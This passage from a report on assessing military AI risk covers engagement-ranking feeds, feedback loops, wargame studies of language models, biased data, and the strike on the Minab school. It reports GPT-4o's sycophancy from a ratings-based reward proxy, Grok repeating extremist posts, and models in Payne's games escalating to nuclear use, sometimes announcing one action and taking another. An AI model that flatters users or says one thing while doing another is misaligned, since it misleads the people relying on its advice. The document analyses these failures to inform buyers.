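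Some military failures cause harm well beyond their direct victims. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that a catastrophic accident could badly damage trust between countries if the force responsible could not explain it or promise it would not happen again. An insurer's mistake is very unlikely to make another state think it is under attack. Khlaaf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that, where the stakes are this high, commercial foundation models should meet the same established risk thresholds as other defence systems.

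### Reaching a verdict

The site-ranking tool shows how the verdicts can differ within a single purchase.

| Failure outside the military | What the buyer finds about the tool | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer's model misses roof damage in poor light | The tool uses the same underlying model and will receive pictures taken at dusk | Carries over |
| Dispatches from Chicago's gunfire detector delay police on emergency calls | The tool dispatches nobody, but its false flags could fill the analysts' queue and delay other work | Carries over in changed form |
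| Uber's software discards a pedestrian's past positions whenever it reclassifies her | The tool examines single still pictures and does not track movement | Does not carry over |
| Arkansas's home-care software mishandles certain medical conditions | The tool might mishandle certain types of building, such as hospitals, but the supplier has published only an overall figure | Unknown: test it on each type of building |

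Each verdict applies to one system in one use. If the force later buys a version that follows vehicles on video, it should look again at Uber's failure. It may also need to revisit a verdict after the supplier updates the system.

### Ranking the lessons

No buyer can test for everything at once, so it has to rank the failures that might carry over. A common shortcut is to score the likelihood and severity of each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. This can put the wrong failure at the top, as in this invented comparison:

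| | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product | What the scores stand for | Average injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 injury, once a year | 1 |
| Failure B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100 injuries, once in 20 years | 5 |

Failure A has the higher product, but failure B would injure five times as many people on average. The scores are ordinal, so they show only the order of the levels. A severity of 5 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. The buyer could just as well have numbered the severity levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The order would be the same, but failure A would have a product of 40 and failure B a product of 10,000.

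Where the buyer can estimate real frequencies and harm, it should multiply those instead, using a range if the evidence is thin. If failure B could happen anywhere from once in 5 years to once in 100, it would cause from 20 injuries a year down to 1 on average. Even at the low end, it would match failure A. The frequency estimate should also reflect how much the force will use the tool. If each scan covers 10,000 sites, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 site checks would turn up about once every ten scans.

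An average gives 100 injuries in one night the same weight as 100 separate injuries over many years, but a government may reasonably see them differently. When there are no usable numbers, as is often the case, the buyer can group failures by how severe and irreversible the harm would be, then order each group by likelihood. A failure that could kill people should stay in the top group unless the buyer has good evidence, not just a guess that it is unlikely, that the mechanism behind it is absent or the conditions for it do not occur.

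For the site-ranking tool, the untested building types would come first, since mistaking a hospital for a military site could contribute to a strike on it. Poor light would probably come second. Missing a military site could also lead to deaths, but the force can photograph most places again by day. The overloaded queue would come third, because the force could add analysts or have the tool flag fewer sites. The queue would have to move up if tired analysts began approving flags without looking at the pictures.

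## Systems that amplify harmful or one-sided content

An AI system amplifies content when it makes it more prominent than it would otherwise be. Social media feeds can amplify hostile posts, and chatbots can amplify a user's existing beliefs. Military tools are rarely designed to hold users' attention, but many could be trained on records they helped create, which can turn a small imbalance in old data into a large one.

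### How a feed comes to favour hostile posts

A feed has far more posts than anyone will read, so a ranking algorithm decides which come first. The platform cannot measure whether a post is worth someone's time. It uses engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, as a proxy:

1. The platform records what each user clicks on, replies to, shares and lingers over.
2. A model learns from these records to predict how likely a user is to react to a new post in each of these ways.
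3. The platform gives each reaction a weight and adds up the weighted predictions to get a score.
4. Posts with the highest scores go to the top, where more people see them and react.
5. Those reactions become new training data, and people who write posts learn what does well.

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

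None of these steps checks whether a post is true or hostile. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a calm post and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For an insulting post, the chances are 4 and 6 per cent. If a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10, the calm post scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and the insulting one 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64. The insulting post ranks higher, even if most of the replies are objections. A false story can outrank its correction in the same way if more people react to it.

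A good study of a recommendation algorithm has to separate what the algorithm adds from what people seek out for themselves, because it is easy to blame the algorithm for too much. MITRE wrote in 2021 that YouTube's recommendations push increasingly extreme videos because these hold most people's attention. But Milli and colleagues point to later studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites.

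### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and village burning against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument" for people spreading hatred, in a country where most users treated Facebook as the whole internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. That November, Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

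These findings are strong evidence of incitement and poor moderation, but they do not show how much the ranking algorithm contributed. The UN mission called for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. Some of the propaganda came from the army, and Facebook banned its commander-in-chief in August 2018. A hateful post could have spread because officers ran many pages, because ordinary users shared it, or because the algorithm put it at the top of people's feeds. Changing the algorithm would fix only the last of these.

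### What experiments on feeds have found

Milli and colleagues measured how Twitter's algorithm changed what users saw. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm picked for each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated both sets. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24). Users did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets to those in the other set. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more tweets that matched their own views.

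That study shows that the algorithm amplified hostile content, but not that it had a lasting effect on anyone's views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists.

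Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to people continuing to follow activist accounts they had followed while the algorithm was on. This might also explain why experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the study did not measure.

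Neither switch changed affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party. Other researchers have shifted it by changing the ranking itself. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), users of X saw either more or less content expressing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes for about a week. The effect was about 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards each party. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that combining rewards for engagement with personalized ranking increased polarization.

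The largest of these tests, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. One alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults down, while another added news from a politically varied set of outlets. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. People also reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably made the effects smaller.

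Together, these experiments are better evidence that engagement ranking promotes hostile posts than that it makes people much more hostile. Gauthier and colleagues' result also suggests that a buyer who switches off a faulty system may not undo all its effects, because what people have done under its influence can remain.

### Flattery and extremism in chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this signal had weakened others that kept flattery in check. The ratings served as a proxy for the quality of an answer, much as clicks do for the quality of a post. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small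 share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to people on X, failed for a different reason that July. It posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed instructions, active for about 16 hours, not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Grok therefore repeated extremist views it found in those posts. xAI removed the instructions and said the underlying language model was not at fault.

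A filter for offensive language might have caught Grok's posts, but it would have missed most of GPT-4o's flattery, which was polite. To fix these problems, OpenAI had to return to an earlier version of its model, while xAI says it only had to change the instructions given to its model.

The Pentagon announced its contract with xAI six days after Grok's antisemitic posts, and it has since announced that Grok will join GenAI.mil. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the posts in a letter to the Defense Secretary with questions about the contract. A technical review would need to find out which instructions the military version is given, who can change them, and whether it reads posts from X. If xAI's explanation is right, a version with different instructions and no access to X might not repeat the failure. But it might still adopt the tone or claims of captured propaganda or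 intercepted messages that an analyst asks it to summarise. Testers can check for this by giving it such material.

Sycophancy is more likely to carry over to military AI, because analysts and commanders also ask leading questions. An officer who asks a chatbot to confirm that a building is a command post may get a confident list of supporting details. The officer would have little reason to doubt the answer, since it matches what they already thought.

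### Proxies in military tools

The supplier of the site-ranking tool might retrain it on which flagged sites analysts open and approve, using approval as a proxy for being right. Analysts who are short of time may approve sites that look familiar, such as a fenced yard with trucks, and leave unusual ones for later. The retrained tool would then put more fenced yards at the top of the list. This is much like how a social feed works, although nobody set out to hold the analysts' attention. The long queue and lack of time that trigger the problem are likely in a war.

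The force might not notice, because the approval rate would rise and analysts would be happier with the list. The analysts also could not correct the problem themselves if only the supplier can change the training. MITRE describes a similar case in Leonia, New Jersey, where navigation apps sent drivers through the town's quiet streets. The town could not change the algorithms, so it fined drivers $200 each. The problem of engagement ranking carries over in changed form wherever a supplier trains a military tool on its users' reactions.

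### How past records can mislead a drone

A tool can also amplify an error without any reaction from its users. Suppose an armed force sends a drone to check sites in two districts, A and B, with equal military activity. For historical reasons, the force holds 60 records of activity in A and 40 in B. Each day the drone visits the district with more records, finds one military site or vehicle, and adds a record.

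| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After day 1 | 61 | 40 | 60.4% |
| After day 50 | 110 | 40 | 73.3% |
| After day 100 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

The drone never visits B. After 100 days, A appears to have four times as much activity as B, although the two districts are still equally active. Every new record is accurate, so an auditor who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

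This example simplifies research on predictive policing, which uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes PredPol, a commercial product that sent officers each day to the areas with the highest predicted crime and then learned from what they found. Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated the use of PredPol for drug crime in Oakland, California. In the simulation, the software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further and further from the estimated rate of drug use.

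Ensign and colleagues' own model is less extreme than the drone example because it chooses each day's destination by weighted chance. It uses an urn with red balls for one district and black balls for the other. The colour of the ball drawn decides where the patrol goes, and if the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If the districts are equal and every visit finds a crime, an urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black balls will hold, on average, 120 red and 80 black after 100 days. A single run can drift in either direction, but the average split stays at 60:40 however long the process runs.

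The urn model turns a small real difference in crime between areas into a large error in where patrols go. If patrols find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to another, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. The researchers also simulated the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, starting with 609 and 379 records. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first area, but the model ended up sending all of them there. The simulation is not evidence of what Oakland's police did, and the true rates are estimates. However, the error occurred even though the researchers assumed that patrols always find crime at its true rate, which favours the software.

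A military version could be worse, because an enemy who notices that the drone never visits B can move there. The records would then point to A while most of the activity was in B. Systems that nominate targets, such as Israel's Gospel and Lavender, would face a similar risk if their developers treated earlier nominations as evidence. Whether the loop occurs depends on how a force plans its flights and trains its software, so a buyer should ask for written descriptions of both.

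### Do language models favour escalation?

A language model that drafts options for a commander could amplify one side of an argument by proposing force more often than human staff would. Researchers have tested this in simulated crises, or wargames. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played the leaders of different countries while another model described the consequences of their decisions. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, found models more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

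In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
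|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. Payne's simulation included random accidents that made some actions more severe than the player intended, and these turned two of GPT-5.2's nuclear moves into all-out war. Deadlines seemed to greatly increase its use of nuclear weapons. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although those scenarios also differed in other ways. None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

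One objection is that a model playing a game may behave differently from one advising a real commander. Payne's games had invented countries and rules for winning, which give a player a reason to take risks. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) partly supports this objection. Several of its nine models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Some also recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. But military staff run exercises and plan for hypothetical wars, so a real user might also frame a question as a game.

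*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to asking for advice. It gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, as part of a larger set, and asked what a named nuclear power should do, with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but nuclear use in less than 2 per cent. On average, they recommended one or the other in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Countries have different nuclear policies, so this gap is not necessarily a bias.

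These rates are far lower than Payne's, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their format, which they say does not approximate real use, left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. The verdict on escalation is therefore "unknown". The next step is to test the system that officers would use, with its own instructions and documents, and see whether its advice changes their decisions.

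The more immediate problem for a buyer is inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice.

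### Design choices that weaken the loops

The drone needs some flights that do not depend on past records. Suppose the force sets aside 20 of the 100 days for random visits, and these happen to split evenly between the districts. The drone makes 90 visits to A and 10 to B, which brings the records to 150 and 50. The totals are still misleading, but the drone has found something on every visit to both districts. If planners rank districts by finds per visit since the flights began, A and B will be equal. However, some random flights will go to places where the force expects to find little.

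Ensign and colleagues suggest a correction that doesn't require changing the prediction software. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one of two areas, the police discard 90 per cent of the finds from that area and 10 per cent of those from the other before updating the model. In their simulations, this brought the predictions close to the true rates. The correction only works if every area has some chance of a visit. No correction could help the original drone, because it had no new data from B.

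Independent sources also help. If a satellite covers both districts equally and adds one report a day for each, the records after 100 days of the original drone flights would be 260 and 140, and A's share would be 65 per cent instead of 80. Ensign and colleagues likewise found that crime reports from residents reduced the runaway effect but did not remove it. The source has to be independent of the drone's findings, so a satellite that photographs only the places where the drone found something does not qualify.

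The supplier of the site-ranking tool could stop using approvals as the main training signal. Instead, analysts who have not seen the tool's scores could label a random sample of flagged and unflagged sites, and the supplier could train the tool on those labels. The supplier should also mark whether each record came from a flag, a random check or an outside report, so that developers can find and remove data that the tool influenced. MITRE recommends setting baseline criteria at the start of a project and then checking whether the system drifts from them. It also suggests capping extreme outcomes, which here could mean limiting the share of flights to any one district.

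Testers can check for sycophancy by asking a chatbot to confirm that a building is a command post, then asking it in a new conversation to confirm that the same building is a school. If it agrees both times, its answers depend on the question rather than the evidence. Jensen and colleagues' methods of asking several times, shuffling the options and letting the model reject all of them would also work as safeguards when a model is used for advice in a crisis. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer and negotiation in another, the commander should see both.

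## Biased, unrepresentative and outdated data

An AI system can work as designed and still give wrong results because of its data. The data may measure something other than what the buyer cares about, leave out some of the people or places the system will be applied to, or be out of date. Hospitals and police forces have had all of these problems, and researchers have measured some of the damage. Armed forces have had similar ones, but the evidence is thinner and officials dispute much of it.

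### Health spending as a proxy for illness

American hospitals use software to decide which patients should get extra help, such as regular contact with a nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product with the records of about 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose risk score was in the top 3 per cent for this help. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

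The software used each patient's predicted medical costs as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of those predictions would not have revealed the bias. The bias arose even though the software did not use race as an input. The researchers calculated that correcting it would raise the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

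Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that made the software, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the bias by 84 per cent. New York State regulators asked UnitedHealth to show that the software did not discriminate.

### Proxies for militancy: Gospel and Lavender

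Israel's army has used two systems in Gaza that raise the same question about proxies. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to be militants. The army has publicly described Gospel as a tool for producing targets quickly. Most of what is known about Lavender comes from *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, for which the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

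According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Its clues included changing phones often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. These are imperfect proxies, since people also change phones because a war has destroyed theirs, or pass an old one to a relative. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked the wrong person for reasons like this.

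The officers said the army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. But the error rate depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One source told Abraham that the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers.

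The army denies using an AI system to identify militants. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that analysts must examine each target independently, but the officers described very brief checks. Neither side has released the model, its training data or the sample, so outsiders cannot check the error rate or tell how many people died because of a wrong score. The published evidence is still enough for a buyer to ask what a similar product's score is based on.

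Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with medical records that showed how sick people were. An army rarely has similar records showing whether someone is a militant, least of all after a strike has killed the person.

### Faces missing from the sample

A system with the right objective can still be trained on unrepresentative data. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The products misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 and 86 per cent of two face datasets that researchers commonly used as benchmarks, so a product could score well on them while failing for many darker-skinned people. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products the following year, error rates for darker-skinned women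 had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to wrongly match photographs of two different people when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. Algorithms developed in Asia had a smaller gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data were part of the cause. Some of the most accurate algorithms had little or no gap.

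In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had wrongly matched a blurred security camera image to his old driving licence photograph. Police held him for about 30 hours, and the case was later dropped. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition result alone, and they agreed to review past cases. Nobody has shown how far an unbalanced training set contributed to this arrest. The image was also poor, and the police did little to check the match.

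*Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (Frenkel, 2024) reported that the face recognition used by Israel's forces sometimes wrongly marked civilians as wanted militants and worked badly on grainy or partly hidden faces. Soldiers detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha after he walked past the cameras at a checkpoint, and released him two days later. The wrong matches could come from the cameras, the watch list or the training data.

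Research on bias in military AI draws mostly on civilian cases, because armed forces seldom publish error rates for different groups of people. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, traces bias to society, development choices and how people use a system. A targeting tool could, for instance, treat being a man of fighting age as a sign of being a fighter. Adding more men to the training data would not fix this if the people labelling the data make the same assumption. A buyer that asks for error rates by weather and building type should also ask for them by demographic group.

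### When conditions change

Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

Researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Random scoring would achieve 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the researchers found 63 per cent in Michigan. At the alert level they chose, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Only 12 per cent of patients with an alert had sepsis.

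This looks like distribution shift, but differences between the patient populations may explain only part of the gap. The Michigan team also defined sepsis differently from Epic and did not count warnings that came after sepsis had begun. Epic disputed the findings, saying hospitals could adjust the alert level. In 2022 it changed the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to STAT News.

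The arrival of COVID-19 gives a clearer example of distribution shift, because the patients changed while the model stayed the same. Wong and colleagues also counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in the weeks before and after the first wave began. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, yet daily alerts rose by 43 per cent. The Michigan hospital switched the alerts off for a time because staff were receiving too many.

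The closest military parallel is a US Air Force experiment that Defense One reported in December 2021. Engineers had trained a target recognition model on images of a single missile, taken from an oblique angle. When they tested it on images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the model was about 90 per cent confident, and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. An analyst who saw only the confidence score would have had no warning of the errors. The result shows how far accuracy can fall, but it may not be typical, because the model was experimental and the Air Force released few details.

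Maven's accuracy fell from about 60 per cent to below 30 in bad conditions, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Human analysts scored 84 per cent overall, Air Force Times reports, but a fair comparison would need their score in the same bad weather, since snow makes it harder for people to see too. The figures are more than two years old, and the Pentagon may have improved the models since.

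Camouflage also lowers accuracy. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told the same outlet that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Teachers had just begun sending children home because of the war, and many parents were still on their way. Airwars (2026), an organisation that investigates civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 73 of them boys. Boys had classes on the ground floor, although many reports call the school a girls' school.

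Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the United States has and Iran does not. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Within two weeks, American officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

#### An old record

The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Satellite pictures show that someone fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). By 2018 its coloured walls were visible from space, and later pictures showed playground markings. Reuters found that the school also had a website with photographs of its pupils.

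People briefed on the inquiry said officers at Central Command took the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. Reuters (2026) separately quoted two sources who said outdated intelligence appeared to have been used. This is the best-supported part of the story, although all these sources are anonymous.

Several people had reportedly noticed the problem beforehand. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but those preparing the strike missed the note, partly because the computer systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the software for preparing targets contained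 warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

Both accounts could be true, but they require different remedies. Connecting the databases would have helped officers find the analyst's note but would not have stopped them from choosing to bypass a warning they had seen.

The neglect may have extended well beyond one building. The Defense Intelligence Agency's rules required staff to recheck developed targets every three to five years. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey describe the account of a former agency analyst, who said that many records went far longer without a review and that senior staff accepted this. If so, other civilian buildings may still be listed in the database as military.

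#### What AI had to do with it

Some reports credit Claude with the first-day targets. Woodcock and Dorsey also cite reports that Grok, which was running inside Maven too, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets in the first four days. Neither total shows that a model proposed the school as a target.

AI could have contributed in several ways:

- A vision model could have looked at a picture of the school and labelled it as military. The published accounts point to an old database record instead.
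- A ranking tool or language model could have treated that record as correct and moved the school up the list. This would fit the accounts, but nobody has published what Maven did with this target.
- AI could have had no part in choosing the building but produced so many other targets that staff had little time to check each one.

The first possibility would call for better training images, the second for a limit on the age of records, and the third for fewer targets or more staff.

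Sources who spoke to Semafor early on blamed people, and its headline read *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Semafor also pointed out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the internal inquiry blamed old intelligence, satellite images that were not updated in time and too much trust in AI. These accounts are partly compatible, since trusting a machine too much is also a human mistake. But the reports do not make clear whether "too much trust in AI" means that officers accepted a particular recommendation or that they assumed the software had checked the data.

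Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir may be right even if Maven displayed the school as a target, because software can accurately display incorrect data. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the question of whether AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow. In their view, AI turned old intelligence into targets faster than people could verify it. This is a plausible account of the campaign as a whole, but it remains unproven for this strike. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), an article on the law of targeting, more cautiously treats Maven's role as only a possibility.

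#### The official inquiry

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry was nearly finished. He said the deaths "correlated" with an American strike but did not accept responsibility, and he described the site as an active Revolutionary Guard base.

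In July, lawmakers demanded the findings, and CNN reported that the military had delayed the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a sharply critical Crust News article, cites an October Bloomberg report that aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were not released before the elections.

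A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It said the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said the report was not credible. The mission cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, 2026).

Until the Pentagon publishes its evidence, a buyer can treat the outdated record as a well-supported contributing cause and AI's contribution as unknown. To determine AI's contribution, investigators would need to check Maven's logs for when this target's record entered the system, whether a model scored it, what warnings appeared and who dismissed them.

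### Why most flags can be wrong

Even with current and representative data, a good tool can produce mostly false flags when it looks for something rare. Suppose the site-ranking tool detects 90 per cent of military sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. With 100 military sites among the 10,000, the results are:

- correct flags: 90% × 100 = 90
- false flags: 5% × 9,900 = 495
- share of flags that are correct: 90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15.4%

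So about 85 per cent of the flagged sites are civilian. The supplier could truthfully say that the tool "detects 90 per cent of military sites" and classifies 95 per cent of all sites correctly. An officer might easily take either figure to mean that a flagged site is probably military. Most of the sepsis model's alerts were also false, partly because only about 7 per cent of the hospital stays involved sepsis.

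The next table changes one number at a time.

| | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Tool detects every military site | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| False alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 of the 10,000 sites are military | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Finding the last ten military sites barely changes how far an analyst can trust a flag. Cutting false alarms changes it much more. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the supplier would have to cut false alarms to 10, or about 0.1 per cent of civilian sites.

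The last row shows why a trial can mislead a buyer even if the tool works equally well everywhere. A supplier who tests it around a naval base, where military sites are common, will see a far higher share of correct flags than a force that scans a whole province. The buyer should redo the calculation with several of its own estimates of the base rate, since any one estimate will be uncertain. If only 20 of the 10,000 sites are military, the tool will produce 18 correct flags and 499 false ones, so 3.5 per cent of its flags will be correct.

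A second source can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the force checks all 585 flags against radio signals, and that this check also detects 90 per cent of military sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. It would keep 81 of the 90 military sites and about 25 of the 495 civilian ones, so about 77 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct, but the force would miss nine more military sites. If the second source is instead an old target database that the supplier also used to train the tool, the two may both be wrong about the same buildings. The second check would then help much less than in this example.

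### What better data can fix

The civilian cases show that developers can fix some data failures once somebody measures them. Changing what the health software predicted removed most of the measured bias. The face analysis companies reduced their errors within about a year of a public test. Both fixes worked without a new kind of AI, but they depended on outsiders who could compare the system's answers with the truth.

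The buyer of the site-ranking tool could require pictures from every season and region in which the tool will be used, and a date on each label. If a record is older than a set limit, the software could hold the site back until someone has compared the record with a new picture. A warning alone may not be enough, given what CNN's sources said about Minab.

Outdated records can also make test results misleading. Suppose the supplier uses a target database as its answer key, and 5 of the 100 sites listed as military have since become schools or clinics. A tool that flags all five as military will score better than one that correctly leaves them out. The buyer needs some test sites that people have recently checked by other means and that the supplier does not use for training.

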